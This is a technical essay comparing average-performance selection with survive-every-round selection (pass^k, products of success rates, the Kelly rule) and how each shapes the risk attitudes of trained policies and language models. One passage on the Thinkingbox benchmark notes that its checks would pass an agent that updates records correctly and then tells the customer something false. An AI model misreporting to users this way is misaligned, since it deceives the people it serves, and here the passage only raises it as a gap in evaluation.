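# How selection for surviving every round shapes the risk attitudes of trained policies

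## Policies, selection and risk attitudes

A policy is the rule, possibly a random one, that an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Investors, foraging animals and AI systems all have policies. Training and evolution both favour policies with better results, and the way results are counted affects how much risk the favoured policies take. The usual method is to average the results. Another is to require success in every round, and the two methods can rank the same pair of policies differently.

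A round is one test, task, step or generation that a policy can pass or fail. Suppose one policy scores 10 points in most rounds but has a 1 in 20 chance in each round of breaking down and scoring nothing, while a safer policy always scores 6. Average-performance selection keeps or reinforces a policy according to its mean score over rounds, so it favors the risky policy, which averages 9.5 points. Survive-every-round selection keeps or reinforces a policy only if it passes every round in a series. Over 20 rounds, the risky policy has only about a 36 percent chance of avoiding a breakdown, and the safer policy never breaks down, so this kind of selection usually keeps only the safer policy. "Survive-every-round selection" is a description rather than an established technical term, although people who test AI agents write pass^k for the chance that all k attempts succeed.

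The points in this example are a reward, a number that scores what happened. Standard reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise the expected reward. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model's situation is the prompt plus the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its reward comes from an automatic check of the answer.

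### Measuring a risk attitude

An agent's risk attitude is how its choices respond to the spread of outcomes when the mean stays fixed. Economists measure it with a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds as good as a given gamble. For example, a coin toss that pays 20 tokens or nothing is worth 10 on average. An agent that would swap the toss for a sure 8 tokens, but for no less, has a certainty equivalent of 8 and is risk averse. An agent with a certainty equivalent of 10 is risk neutral, and one with a certainty equivalent above 10 is risk seeking.

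Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered language models a choice between this gamble and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each offer 50 times and looked for the point at which a model switched from the toss to the sure amount. Because the offers rose in whole tokens, a model counts as neutral in their set-up if it prefers the toss to 9 sure tokens but prefers 10 sure tokens to the toss, which puts its switching point at about 9.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, which is clearly risk-averse, and GPT-5.6 switched at 9.49.

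The same researchers point out that an agent might turn down a gamble because it dislikes the spread or because it has little use for a large amount of the good on offer. A certainty equivalent does not separate these two reasons. For example, a person who needs 8 tokens for a bus fare and has nothing else to buy will take a sure 8 over a gamble, but that choice tells us nothing about their attitude to risk.

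### Averages and growth

Rewards in the opening example add up from round to round, but wealth and populations multiply, and then the average can be badly misleading. If each round either doubles or halves an agent's wealth with equal probability, the arithmetic mean of the two factors is 1.25, which looks like growth of 25 percent a round. The geometric mean, which is the constant factor per round that would give the same total growth as the varying factors, is √(2 × 0.5) = 1. A doubling and a halving cancel, so there is no growth over time.

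After ten rounds, the expected wealth is 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3 times the start, but the median agent has exactly what it began with, and 38 percent of agents have less. The average is high because a few agents are very lucky. One agent in 1,024, for example, doubles its wealth in all ten rounds and ends with 1,024 times its stake.

A sure factor of 1.1 per round has a lower arithmetic mean than the gamble, but over ten rounds it multiplies wealth by about 2.6, which easily beats the gamble's typical result. An agent that cares only about long-run growth would take any sure factor above 1 over the toss, so its certainty equivalent for the toss is 1, against an expected factor of 1.25. It behaves as if averse to risk in every round, though it need not dislike spread as such. The Kelly rule for repeated bets starts from this observation and stakes the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected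 logarithm of wealth. A single factor of zero makes the geometric mean of the whole series zero, however good the other rounds were.

### Randomness and confidence

Policy entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. It is the sum of −p log p over the actions, where p is the probability of each action. With logarithms to base 2, a policy that goes left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. At 90/10 the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and at 100/0 it is zero because the policy always does the same thing. For a language model, Xu and colleagues average this entropy over the tokens of its answers. A rapid fall towards zero during training is called entropy collapse.

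An agent is calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred predictions a 90 percent chance is calibrated if about ninety come true and overconfident if only seventy do.

A policy's entropy and its calibration are different properties, but they are easy to confuse, especially in language models, where researchers often treat a concentrated distribution over next tokens as a sign of confidence. A policy that always gives the same answer has zero entropy, yet it may still assign that answer a well-calibrated 60 percent probability of being correct. Calibration can also be very poor when entropy is high, as when a policy picks answers by coin toss and assigns each one a probability of 100 percent.

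### Choosing among policies and reinforcing actions within one

One kind of selection is evolutionary search, in which an engineer runs many policies, scores each on its whole record, discards the poor ones and copies the rest with small random changes. An engineer who saves copies of a network during training (checkpoints) and keeps the one with the best test score is doing the same thing without the random changes. Both methods keep or discard a policy as a whole, so a surviving policy retains its useless habits along with its useful ones.

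Policy-gradient methods adjust a single policy, making actions that led to above-average reward more probable and the others less so. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, samples several answers to one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, every token in the correct answers gets a weight of about +1.73 and every token in the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the rewards don't change the policy. The policy survives in both cases and continues to the next question with its probabilities at most slightly changed.

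*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) contrasts reinforcement with selection using the example of two animals that flee the same danger, leaving food behind. One remembers where the food was and returns for it later, while the other just runs. Reinforcing the act of fleeing affects both animals in the same way, whereas selection over whole lives can distinguish between them.

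There is a reasonable case that the distinction between selection and learning matters less than it seems. Evolutionary game theory describes selection in a population with the replicator equation, in which the share xᵢ of each type changes at the rate xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), its share times the gap between its fitness and the population's average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents the same equation as the limit of certain reinforcement-learning updates as their step size approaches zero, following a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin. Conversely, *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) shows that a simple mutate-and-select algorithm follows the gradient in expectation when mutations are small.

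But the match depends on those provisos and on the exact update. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that plain gradient ascent on a mixture of policies follows something close to the replicator equation, and that only a modified version, natural gradient ascent, recovers the equation itself. With large mutations, selection and gradient descent can behave completely differently. The essay *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* describes a network with two identical modules whose output turns to garbage whenever the modules differ. Random mutation almost never changes both in the same way, so selection leaves them unchanged, while gradient descent changes both at once.

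A population of policies can also score well on average when the policy at its centre scores badly. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied evolution strategies (ES), a method that makes many copies of a policy with random noise added to their parameters, scores each copy, and moves the central policy towards the copies that scored best. One test landscape was a hill with a small pit of zero reward at its summit. With enough noise, ES settled the central policy in the middle of the pit, because ES maximises the copies' average score and the copies scattered around the central policy scored well. Ordinary gradient-following stopped at the rim. The fact that a population does best therefore doesn't show that its central policy does well.

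This is now relevant to large models as well as small networks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied ES to language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 noisy copies per step. Their version adds noise once, to the parameters, and each copy then answers deterministically, whereas GRPO draws fresh randomness at every token. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with each method, rewarding correct answers to school mathematics problems and matching the computing budgets. Token entropy on separate science questions dropped substantially under GRPO but changed only modestly under ES. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) also found that the two methods reached similar accuracy through nearly perpendicular changes to the parameters.

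These experiments do not test selection for survival, because they rewarded average performance and ES blends its copies, whereas a strict selector would discard most of them. They do show that the same reward can leave a policy more or less random depending on the training procedure. One likely reason is that a population can vary widely even when every policy in it is deterministic and so has zero entropy. A single policy can explore only through its own randomness, which reinforcement tends to remove.

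Learning within a single agent can also produce caution, without any selection for it. An agent that tries a risky option, has bad luck and then avoids it never sees the later results that would have corrected its low estimate. After good luck, the agent keeps choosing the option, so later results correct its overestimate. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* presents a formal theory of this effect, in which a risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same mean and symmetric outcomes, even when it learns optimally. If the gamble instead has a long tail of bad outcomes, the learner can end up risk seeking. However, in the experiments that Biele, Erev and Ert report in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, where payoffs shifted over time, the typical participant did not learn to be risk averse.

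Both levels can operate together. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues used evolutionary search to find good learning rules for simulated bumblebees foraging for nectar. The bees were risk averse even when they had evolved in a world without risk. Their caution was a by-product of how they learned, so the plausible explanation that risky worlds had eliminated reckless bees would have been false.

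### Behaviour and preference

The discussion so far treats a risk attitude as a pattern in choices, but people often use the term in a stronger sense, to mean a preference that the agent represents and acts on. For example, two trading programs could behave identically on a small account, turning down the same large bets. One computes the expected logarithm of its wealth, and the other follows a fixed rule against staking more than 1,000 dollars. If the account were a hundred times larger, only the first would raise its stakes.

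Selection acts on behaviour, so it cannot separate two programs unless some round makes them act differently. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, treats a "motivation" as a model that helps predict a system's decisions, without claiming that the system contains a corresponding mechanism. *From personas to intentions* stresses the risk of relying only on such predictive models, because systems that behave identically on almost every ordinary input may be pursuing different objectives, and the difference may show only in rare cases. These differences matter for survival because ruin tends to happen in rare cases.

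Measurements on language models partly support this. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models look risk neutral because they calculate the expected value and pick the larger number. Older models in their tests moved towards neutrality when the format made the calculation easier, for instance by letting them reason step by step before answering. This suggests that the neutrality reflects arithmetic more than temperament. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, compared 54 language models and found that answers to ordinary survey questions about risk predicted how risky the models' advice was on real personal dilemmas, while choices between lotteries did not. However, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that five of six models kept nearly the same ranking by caution across three tasks. Some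 of these systems may well have stable dispositions, but offering them a coin toss for tokens looks like a poor way to detect those dispositions.

We can ask of a policy selected for surviving every round how much variance it accepts for a given mean, whether it randomises or always acts the same way in the same situation, and whether it is overconfident, expressing more certainty than its record justifies. The answers may depend on what counts as surviving, whether one agent or many copies bear the risk, and whether the same chance events affect all the copies.

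## Passing every round compared with a high average

Let p be the probability that a policy passes a given task on one attempt. A policy has a separate p for each task, so ranking policies requires combining these values into one number. Average-performance selection uses their mean, which is pass@1 for the whole set, or the chance that a single attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds. Survive-every-round selection uses the chance of passing every round in a series, and how that is calculated depends on what the series contains.

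If attempts are independent, the chance of passing all of them is the product of their individual probabilities, whether they are at different tasks or the same one. For k attempts at the same task, each with probability p of passing, the product is p^k, which is pass^k for that task. Evaluators with many tasks usually calculate p^k for each task and then average the results.

Suppose an even policy independently passes each of ten tasks with probability 0.9, while an uneven policy always passes nine of them and passes the tenth with probability 0.2. The uneven policy has the higher mean, 0.92 against 0.90, but its chance of passing all ten is only 0.20, compared with 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for the even policy. Doing badly on one task lowers the mean by at most 0.1, but the chance of passing all ten can never exceed the chance of passing that one task.

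### Two versions of "every round" that disagree

A demand for unbroken success can favour either even or uneven policies, depending on how success is measured. Suppose an even policy passes each of two tasks with probability 0.7, while an uneven policy passes one with probability 1.0 and the other with probability 0.4. Both have a mean of 0.70. The product of the two probabilities is higher for the even policy, at 0.49 against 0.40, but average pass^4 is much higher for the uneven policy, at (1.0⁴ + 0.4⁴)/2 = 0.51 against 0.7⁴ = 0.24.

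The ranking reverses because average pass^4 averages across tasks after the repetition, so a poor record on one task no longer erases the credit for a perfect record on the other. Repetition alone would not reverse it. If the series required four passes on both tasks, the even policy would again be ahead, surviving with probability 0.49⁴, or about 0.058, compared with 0.40⁴, or about 0.026, for the uneven one.

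Both calculations describe real situations. Suppose an agent has many customers, half of whom send it one of the tasks every day and half the other. After four days, about 51 percent of customers have never had a failure under the uneven policy, compared with 24 percent under the even policy. But a customer who needs both tasks done every day is better off with the even policy.

The mathematical reason is that the two criteria curve in opposite directions. Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms of p, and a drop in p lowers the logarithm more than an equal rise increases it. Going from 0.7 down to 0.4 lowers the logarithm by 0.56, while going from 0.7 up to 1.0 raises it by only 0.36. With the fourth power, the same drop lowers the value by 0.21 and the same rise increases it by 0.76.

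If we treat the choice of task as a gamble over success rates, the certainty equivalent from the previous section shows the risk attitude of each metric. The uneven policy has the same product as a policy with a success rate of 0.63 on both tasks, and the same average pass^4 as one with a rate of 0.85 on both. Its mean success rate is 0.70, which lies between the two, so the product penalizes spread across tasks (risk aversion) and average pass^4 rewards it (risk seeking).

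The length of the series can also change the ranking. If the even policy improves to 0.8 on both tasks, it beats the uneven policy on average pass^2, 0.64 to 0.58, but falls slightly behind on average pass^3, 0.51 to 0.53. As k grows, average pass^k approaches the share of tasks that a policy never fails, so a task it fails even rarely adds almost nothing once k is large enough.

### How each criterion directs training

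A training step slightly changes a policy's parameters, and so slightly changes its success probability p on each task. The derivative of the criterion with respect to p determines how much a small gain on one task counts. It is 1 for the mean, 1/p for the logarithm of the product, and k·p^(k−1) for pass^k.

| Success rate p | Mean | Log of the product | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.03 |
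| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 2.92 |

Under the logarithm, an extra percentage point of success is worth 4.5 times as much on a task with a success rate of 0.2 as on one with a success rate of 0.9. Under pass^4, it is worth only about 1/91 as much. A trainer who uses the logarithm therefore focuses on improving the tasks the policy does worst on, while one who uses average pass^4 focuses on those it already does best on.

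The product and its logarithm rank policies identically, but the logarithm is more practical as a reward. Its derivative with respect to a task's pass probability p is 1/p, while the derivative of the product is 1/p multiplied by the product itself, which is tiny for a weak policy. If a policy passes each of ten tasks with probability 0.3, it would earn a reward for passing all ten about six times in a million attempts.

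The effect of training depends on both these weights and how easily p moves, and p barely moves when it is close to 0 or 1. In the simplest model, where one parameter sets the log-odds of success on each task, p changes at a rate of p(1−p) with respect to that parameter. Multiplying by the weight for pass^k gives k·p^k·(1−p), which is largest at p = k/(k+1). Training on pass^4 would therefore push hardest on tasks that the policy passes 80 percent of the time, and training on pass^20 would push hardest on those it passes about 95 percent of the time.

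The standard algorithms for training language models differ in this respect, although their designers rarely chose them for it. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) covers methods that, like GRPO, sample several answers to each question and reinforce the right ones. It shows that the weight a method places on each answer determines which function of p it maximises, averaged over questions.

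Plain REINFORCE gives each right answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0, which maximises the mean of p, the probability of answering a question correctly. Rejection sampling keeps only the right answers to each question and averages over them, which comes close to maximising the mean of log p. Suppose a model gets one question right once in eight attempts and another question right all eight times. Rejection sampling gives each question one averaged update, so the single right answer to the harder question counts eight times as much as each right answer to the easier one.

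The match with the logarithm is imperfect for questions the model rarely gets right. For M sampled answers, the formula that Davis and Recht derive implies a weight of (1−(1−p)^M)/p, where p is the chance that an answer is right. With eight answers, a question that the model gets right 1 percent of the time has a weight of about 7.7, compared with 100 under the true logarithm. The usual procedure skips a question that produces no right answer, so it gives too little weight to the weakest tasks, which affect the product most. Sampling until the model produces a fixed number of right answers would give the exact logarithm, but hard questions would need many more samples.

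GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, comes close to maximising the arcsine of the square root of p. Its weight is proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises towards both ends. So GRPO has some of the logarithm's emphasis on weak tasks and some of pass^k's emphasis on strong ones. In practice, groups of eight answers limit the weight to about 2.6 at either end.

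The learning signal is also sporadic near p = 1. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that a group of answers gives GRPO no learning signal when all of them are right, just as when all are wrong. At a success rate of 0.99, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no failure, but a policy with that success rate has an 18 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts.

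Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of function matters much. With a single question, maximising any increasing function of p also maximises p. With many questions, a sufficiently flexible model maximises all of these functions by answering every question correctly. They compare the dispute over algorithms to the old one over loss functions for classifiers, and see no reason to prefer any other function to plain p.

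That argument holds at the optimum, but real training usually stops well short of it. Before then, the choice of function determines which tasks improve first, and improving performance on one task can worsen it on another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses one such conflict, in which reweighting questions to raise pass@k can lower pass@1.

### Where AI training and testing require every round

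Many procedures average results at one level and require success every time at the level below. Code generation is the simplest case. As *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) explains, a trainer can reward a program for the number of unit tests it passes, or only if it passes all of them. A program that passes nine out of ten tests gets most of the credit under the first rule and none under the second. *Beyond Binary* (2026) proposes replacing the strict rule with partial credit, so that the model can still learn from near misses.

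The tests of one program are not independent, however, because a single misunderstanding by the model may make the program fail several of them at once. The chance of passing every test is then usually higher than the product of the separate pass rates, so using that product would make the strict rule look harsher than it is.

Selecting for high average performance across long tasks can amount to selecting for surviving every step within them. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that take many steps and receive a single reward at the end, and its stated objective is ordinary expected reward. If any mistake is fatal, that expected reward depends on the product of the chances of getting each step right. An agent with a 99 percent chance of getting each step right finishes a 100-step task about 37 percent of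 the time, while one with a 99.5 percent chance finishes about 61 percent of the time.

An end-of-task reward is also an imprecise way to teach reliability. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that every step of a failed run gets the same negative weight, even the correct ones. If an agent makes 99 good moves and one fatal one, training discourages all 100, and only comparison with many other runs reveals which move was at fault.

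But many mistakes are not fatal, and an agent that notices one can go back. A longer task also doesn't necessarily offer more chances to fail. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. On software tasks, a score with partial credit fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One plausible reason is that the time a person needs for a task doesn't reliably predict how many steps an agent needs, a mismatch the researchers noticed in their pilot study.

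Some training environments end the episode at the first failure. In the cart-pole exercise, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a point for every time step until the pole falls. With no time limit, a policy with a 99 percent chance of surviving each step lasts about 100 steps on average, and one with a 99.5 percent chance lasts about 200. Halving the failure rate doubles the average score, so the pressure towards safety is strong. But a policy that fails late keeps the points it has earned, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give it zero.

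A related device cancels the whole reward after one forbidden act. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents industrial quality-control problems in which they had to check their data at each stage and stop or change course if a check failed. A binary gate set the reward to zero if an agent opened data it was not entitled to see. No agent did so in the reported runs, so the gate's effect on behaviour remains unknown.

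Agents in that benchmark failed on the route as a whole, which counts as a success only if every decision along it is right. At the matched decision points, agents chose correctly 92 percent of the time when they should have continued and 19 percent of the time when they should have stopped. About five in six decisions called for continuing, so an average over all decisions makes these agents look far better than they are on any task that calls for a stop.

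A release gate, where a developer ships a model only if it passes every test on a list, applies the rule to a finished policy. It selects between whole policies, and the result is noisy when each test is run only once. With ten tests, the gate would pass the even policy from the start of this section 35 percent of the time and the uneven one 20 percent of the time. Passing the gate once would therefore be weak evidence about which of the two the developer had.

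All these procedures also depend on what the check detects. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a test environment called Thinkingbox in which agents handle business requests such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. A run must pass every one of a set of checks at the end, so one wrong record fails it. Of nearly 80,000 failed runs, 85 percent had ended cleanly, with a normal closing message, and would have passed a check that tested only for a clean ending.

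On 477 of the 507 tasks, even the strict checks cover only the company's records, so an agent that makes the right change and then tells the customer something false still passes. Selection on those results would reward correct records whether or not the agent is honest about them.

### What repeated runs show

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks. Five of the models show how much the rankings change with the criterion.

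| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks always passed | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 89.4% | 38 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, passed 58 percent of individual runs. If every run had independently had a 58 percent chance of success, it would have passed all 20 runs on about one task in 50,000. Its actual pass^20 was 47 percent. The estimate is wrong because it assumes the same success rate for every task. Astra passed 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time, and succeeded about half the time on the remaining 129. Success depended much more on the task than on chance differences between runs.

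The correct way to calculate pass^k is to raise each task's own success rate to the power k before averaging. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, illustrate a mixture of hard and easy tasks with an agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80 percent of the time on the rest. Its mean success rate is 0.35, which gives 0.015 when raised to the fourth power. Its average pass^4 is 0.10, nearly seven times as high, and almost all of that comes from the easy quarter.

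Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has almost the same average as Astra but the opposite profile. It passed 408 tasks in some runs but not all, and failed only 31 in every run. As in the invented examples, the two versions of "every round" rank the models differently. Astra is far ahead on pass^20, but Kimi-K3 is ahead on the product over tasks. The observed product is zero for both, since each failed some tasks in every run. But if each of those tasks has a true success rate of 1 percent, the published counts imply a geometric mean across tasks of at least 0.25 for Kimi-K3 and at most 0.22 for Astra.

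Li and colleagues estimated pass^20 by raising each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this overstates the true value on average because the function is convex, so pass rates that are too high by chance raise the estimate more than rates that are too low reduce it. Counting only tasks with 20 passes out of 20 avoids that bias and gives Astra 45.6 percent and Kimi-K3 13.4 percent, so the contrast remains. A policy with a true pass rate of 97 percent would pass all 20 runs more than half the time, so a perfect record does not prove that a policy never fails.

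Other repeated-run tests have had similar results. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 19.3 percent of single runs on 87 tasks. If every run had an independent 19.3 percent chance of passing, the agent would pass five in a row on about 0.03 percent of tasks. It did so on 12 tasks (13.8 percent), half of the 24 it passed at least once. Differences between tasks accounted for 78 percent of the variance in its scores.

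The pattern also holds at much higher success rates. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) reports on a planning model that passed about 85 percent of single attempts on one test set and passed all ten attempts on 61 percent of tasks. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed all ten on 21 percent. The older result that made pass^k well known shows the same pattern. Khanal and colleagues note that GPT-4o scored 61 percent on a single attempt at the retail tasks of τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, and 25 percent on eight in a row. Independent attempts would have given about 2 percent.

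People who multiply an average success rate by itself to forecast reliability will usually underestimate how many tasks an agent can repeat safely. They may also overestimate its chances on the other tasks, because retries don't help with a task the policy never passes. An evaluator learns a great deal from a long selection series about tasks with success rates of 80 or 90 percent, which look solved after a few runs but aren't. The long series adds little about tasks the agent always fails, because a handful of runs would expose those.

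### Training directly for repeated success

No published experiment appears to train a language model directly on pass^k, although one may exist. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) offers the nearest general framework, which lets the trainer reward any function of k answers, but its experiments use only pass@k. Researchers mostly use pass^k to evaluate models. *WRIT* (2026), for example, trains customer-service agents to imitate good conversations, then measures how often they succeed in four out of four attempts.

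Davis and Recht give a recipe for building a training rule from almost any function of p, and the recipe is exact for p^k when the trainer samples at least k answers. With eight answers to a question, the rule for pass^4 would give a right answer a weight of 4 if the other seven were also right, about 0.11 if only three of them were, and zero if fewer were. A model that was weak on a question would therefore learn nothing from its occasional successes. The rule can only begin to work once another method has made the model fairly good, which may be one reason why nobody seems to use it on its own.

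Two related methods try to reduce bad outcomes without requiring the policy to pass every round. *RiskPO* (2025) replaces the mean reward with a risk-averse objective that depends on the distribution of rewards. *TAP* (2026) gives extra weight to the worst runs in each group and describes a problem that may affect similar methods. As the policy improves, its runs become more alike, the gap between the worst and the rest shrinks, and the extra weight fades. Training then drifts back to maximising the mean when the remaining failures are rare. *TAP* proposes dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation before adding the weight, so that the worst run stands out by the same amount throughout training.

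Training directly on a criterion might still work poorly, even if it is the right criterion for choosing between finished policies. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a method that trains on pass@16 with one that approximates the logarithm of p, and the logarithmic method scored higher even on pass@16. It also beat plain REINFORCE on pass@1, which REINFORCE maximises.

Ordinary training can also improve reliability without aiming at it. Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, on separate Thinkingbox tasks, with a reward of 1 for a run that passed every check. Its pass@1 on the benchmark rose from 51.7 to 60.8 percent. Milletarì and Kundu found that the trained model was better at repeating a success five or 20 times, but the share of tasks it could pass at least once in 20 attempts had hardly changed. The training had mainly made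 the model more consistent on tasks it could already pass some of the time.

The observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. With 20 runs per task, many of the small changes in both directions must be noise, so the count of 126 overstates the damage. Still, the choice between criteria would be unimportant only if training improved every task at once, and the declines are a reason to doubt that it does.

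The choice of training tasks may also have limited the gain in reliability. Li and colleagues removed tasks that the untrained model seemed to pass less than 8 percent of the time, as too hard, and those it seemed to pass at least 90 percent of the time, as too easy. Removing both makes sense for raising the average, because such tasks produce few groups with mixed results. But a policy that succeeds on 90 percent of attempts passes 20 in a row only 12 percent of the time. By the calculation above, training on pass^20 pushes hardest at a success rate of about 95 percent, so the discarded "easy" tasks were among the most useful for improving it.

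Changing how an agent works can also raise reliability without training. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave models 17 engineering simulation problems and accepted a program only if it matched a reference on every input they tried. Claude Opus 5, working alone and able to run and revise its code, had a pass@3 of 96.5 percent and a pass^3 of 77.1 percent. In an exploratory set-up where one agent wrote the code and another wrote the tests, pass@3 rose by only about one point, to 97.6 percent, while pass^3 rose to 88.8 percent. This is probably because a separate tester catches errors that the coder would repeat in its own tests, a fault that Hamdi and colleagues found in 28.5 percent of the failed runs they examined. With 17 tasks and five runs of each, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

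## Compounding rewards and the Kelly rule

The tasks in the previous section start afresh each time, but a bettor takes the result of one round into the next. Suppose someone repeatedly stakes a fraction f of their current wealth on the same kind of bet. With probability p they gain b for each unit staked, and otherwise they lose a for each unit staked. One round then multiplies their wealth by 1 + bf or by 1 − af. Over a long series the share of wins settles near p, so the growth rate per round approaches the expected logarithm of the factor:

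g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − af)

The slope of this function is pb/(1 + bf) − (1 − p)a/(1 − af). Setting the slope to zero and solving for f gives the Kelly fraction:

f* = p/a − (1 − p)/b

The function curves downwards everywhere, so this is its highest point. If the answer is negative, the best stake is zero. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the idea in 1956.

For an even-money bet in which a loss takes the whole stake, a and b are both 1. If the bet is on a coin that wins 60 percent of the time, the Kelly stake is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 percent of wealth. The table compares this stake with three others for a bettor who starts with 1 unit.

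| Stake | Mean factor per round | Geometric mean per round | Mean wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.015 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.020 | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 1.08 | 0.998 | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0 | 83 million | 0 |

Halving the Kelly stake keeps about three quarters of the growth rate, while doubling it removes all of the growth, so mistakes about the odds can be expensive. A bettor who believed this coin won 70 percent of the time would stake 40 percent of their bankroll and slowly lose money on a bet that favours them.

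The Kelly rule penalises spread only to the extent that it slows growth. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* applies a stricter criterion to the same coin by dividing the average log growth by its standard deviation. It concludes that the best stake is zero.

### Staking everything

Expected wealth after T rounds of the 60/40 coin is (1 + 0.2f)^T, which rises with f, so staking everything maximises it. After ten rounds, only 0.6 percent of people who do this still have any money, but their winnings bring the average over everyone to 6.2 times the starting wealth. With more rounds, the chance of never having lost shrinks towards zero while the average grows by 20 percent a round. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* describes this as Kelly's first insight.

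Letting the bettor change the stake after each toss makes no difference. The AI researcher Abram Demski explains why in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*. The expectation of a product of independent factors is the product of their expectations, so someone who wants as much money as possible on average should maximise the expected factor in every round, whatever the earlier results. For this coin, that means staking everything on each toss until the first loss.

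Expected value can still be a good guide when ruin is possible. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a fast route, earning 90 points a trip with a 1 percent risk of destruction, or a safe route that earns 80. The fast route averages about 89 points a trip, so it looks better when each trip is considered alone. But a destroyed robot earns nothing afterwards, so the expected total for the fast route can never exceed 8,910 points, and the safe route overtakes it at the 23rd trip. A trainer who maximises the expected total over a long series therefore gets a cautious robot. With the coin, a longer series only increases the expected-value advantage of staking everything, because the few lucky bettors have had longer to compound their winnings.

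### Going broke and losing a lot

If money is infinitely divisible and every bet could lose, a Kelly bettor never goes broke, because they always stake less than all their wealth. Someone who stakes 99 percent of their wealth on each flip of the 60/40 coin never reaches zero either. Selection that removed only bankrupt bettors would keep both, even though the typical 99-percent bettor soon has almost nothing.

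Kelly bettors can also lose most of their money. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation of 700 successive bets at various odds, each with an expected profit of 14 percent of the stake. Each of the 1,000 runs started with a wealth of 1,000. Median final wealth was 17,269 with full Kelly stakes and 8,043 with half-Kelly stakes, but the worst full-Kelly run ended with 18, compared with 145 for half Kelly. Bettors finished with more than half of their starting wealth in 91.6 percent of full-Kelly runs and 99 percent of half-Kelly runs.

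These figures describe only where the runs ended, and the chance of a large loss along the way is higher. When bets are small and frequent, a full-Kelly bettor's chance of ever falling to a fraction x of their starting wealth is x, and a half-Kelly bettor's chance is x³. The chance of losing half the starting wealth at some point is therefore 50 percent for full Kelly and 12.5 percent for half Kelly.

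If "surviving every round" means never falling below half of the starting wealth, selection favours stakes well below the Kelly stake, and not betting at all is the safest policy. The Kelly stake does best when selection is based on relative wealth after many rounds, or on relative numbers of descendants, as with seeds that face good and bad years. A bettor who must reach a target by a deadline may need to stake more than Kelly.

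### Growth and preference

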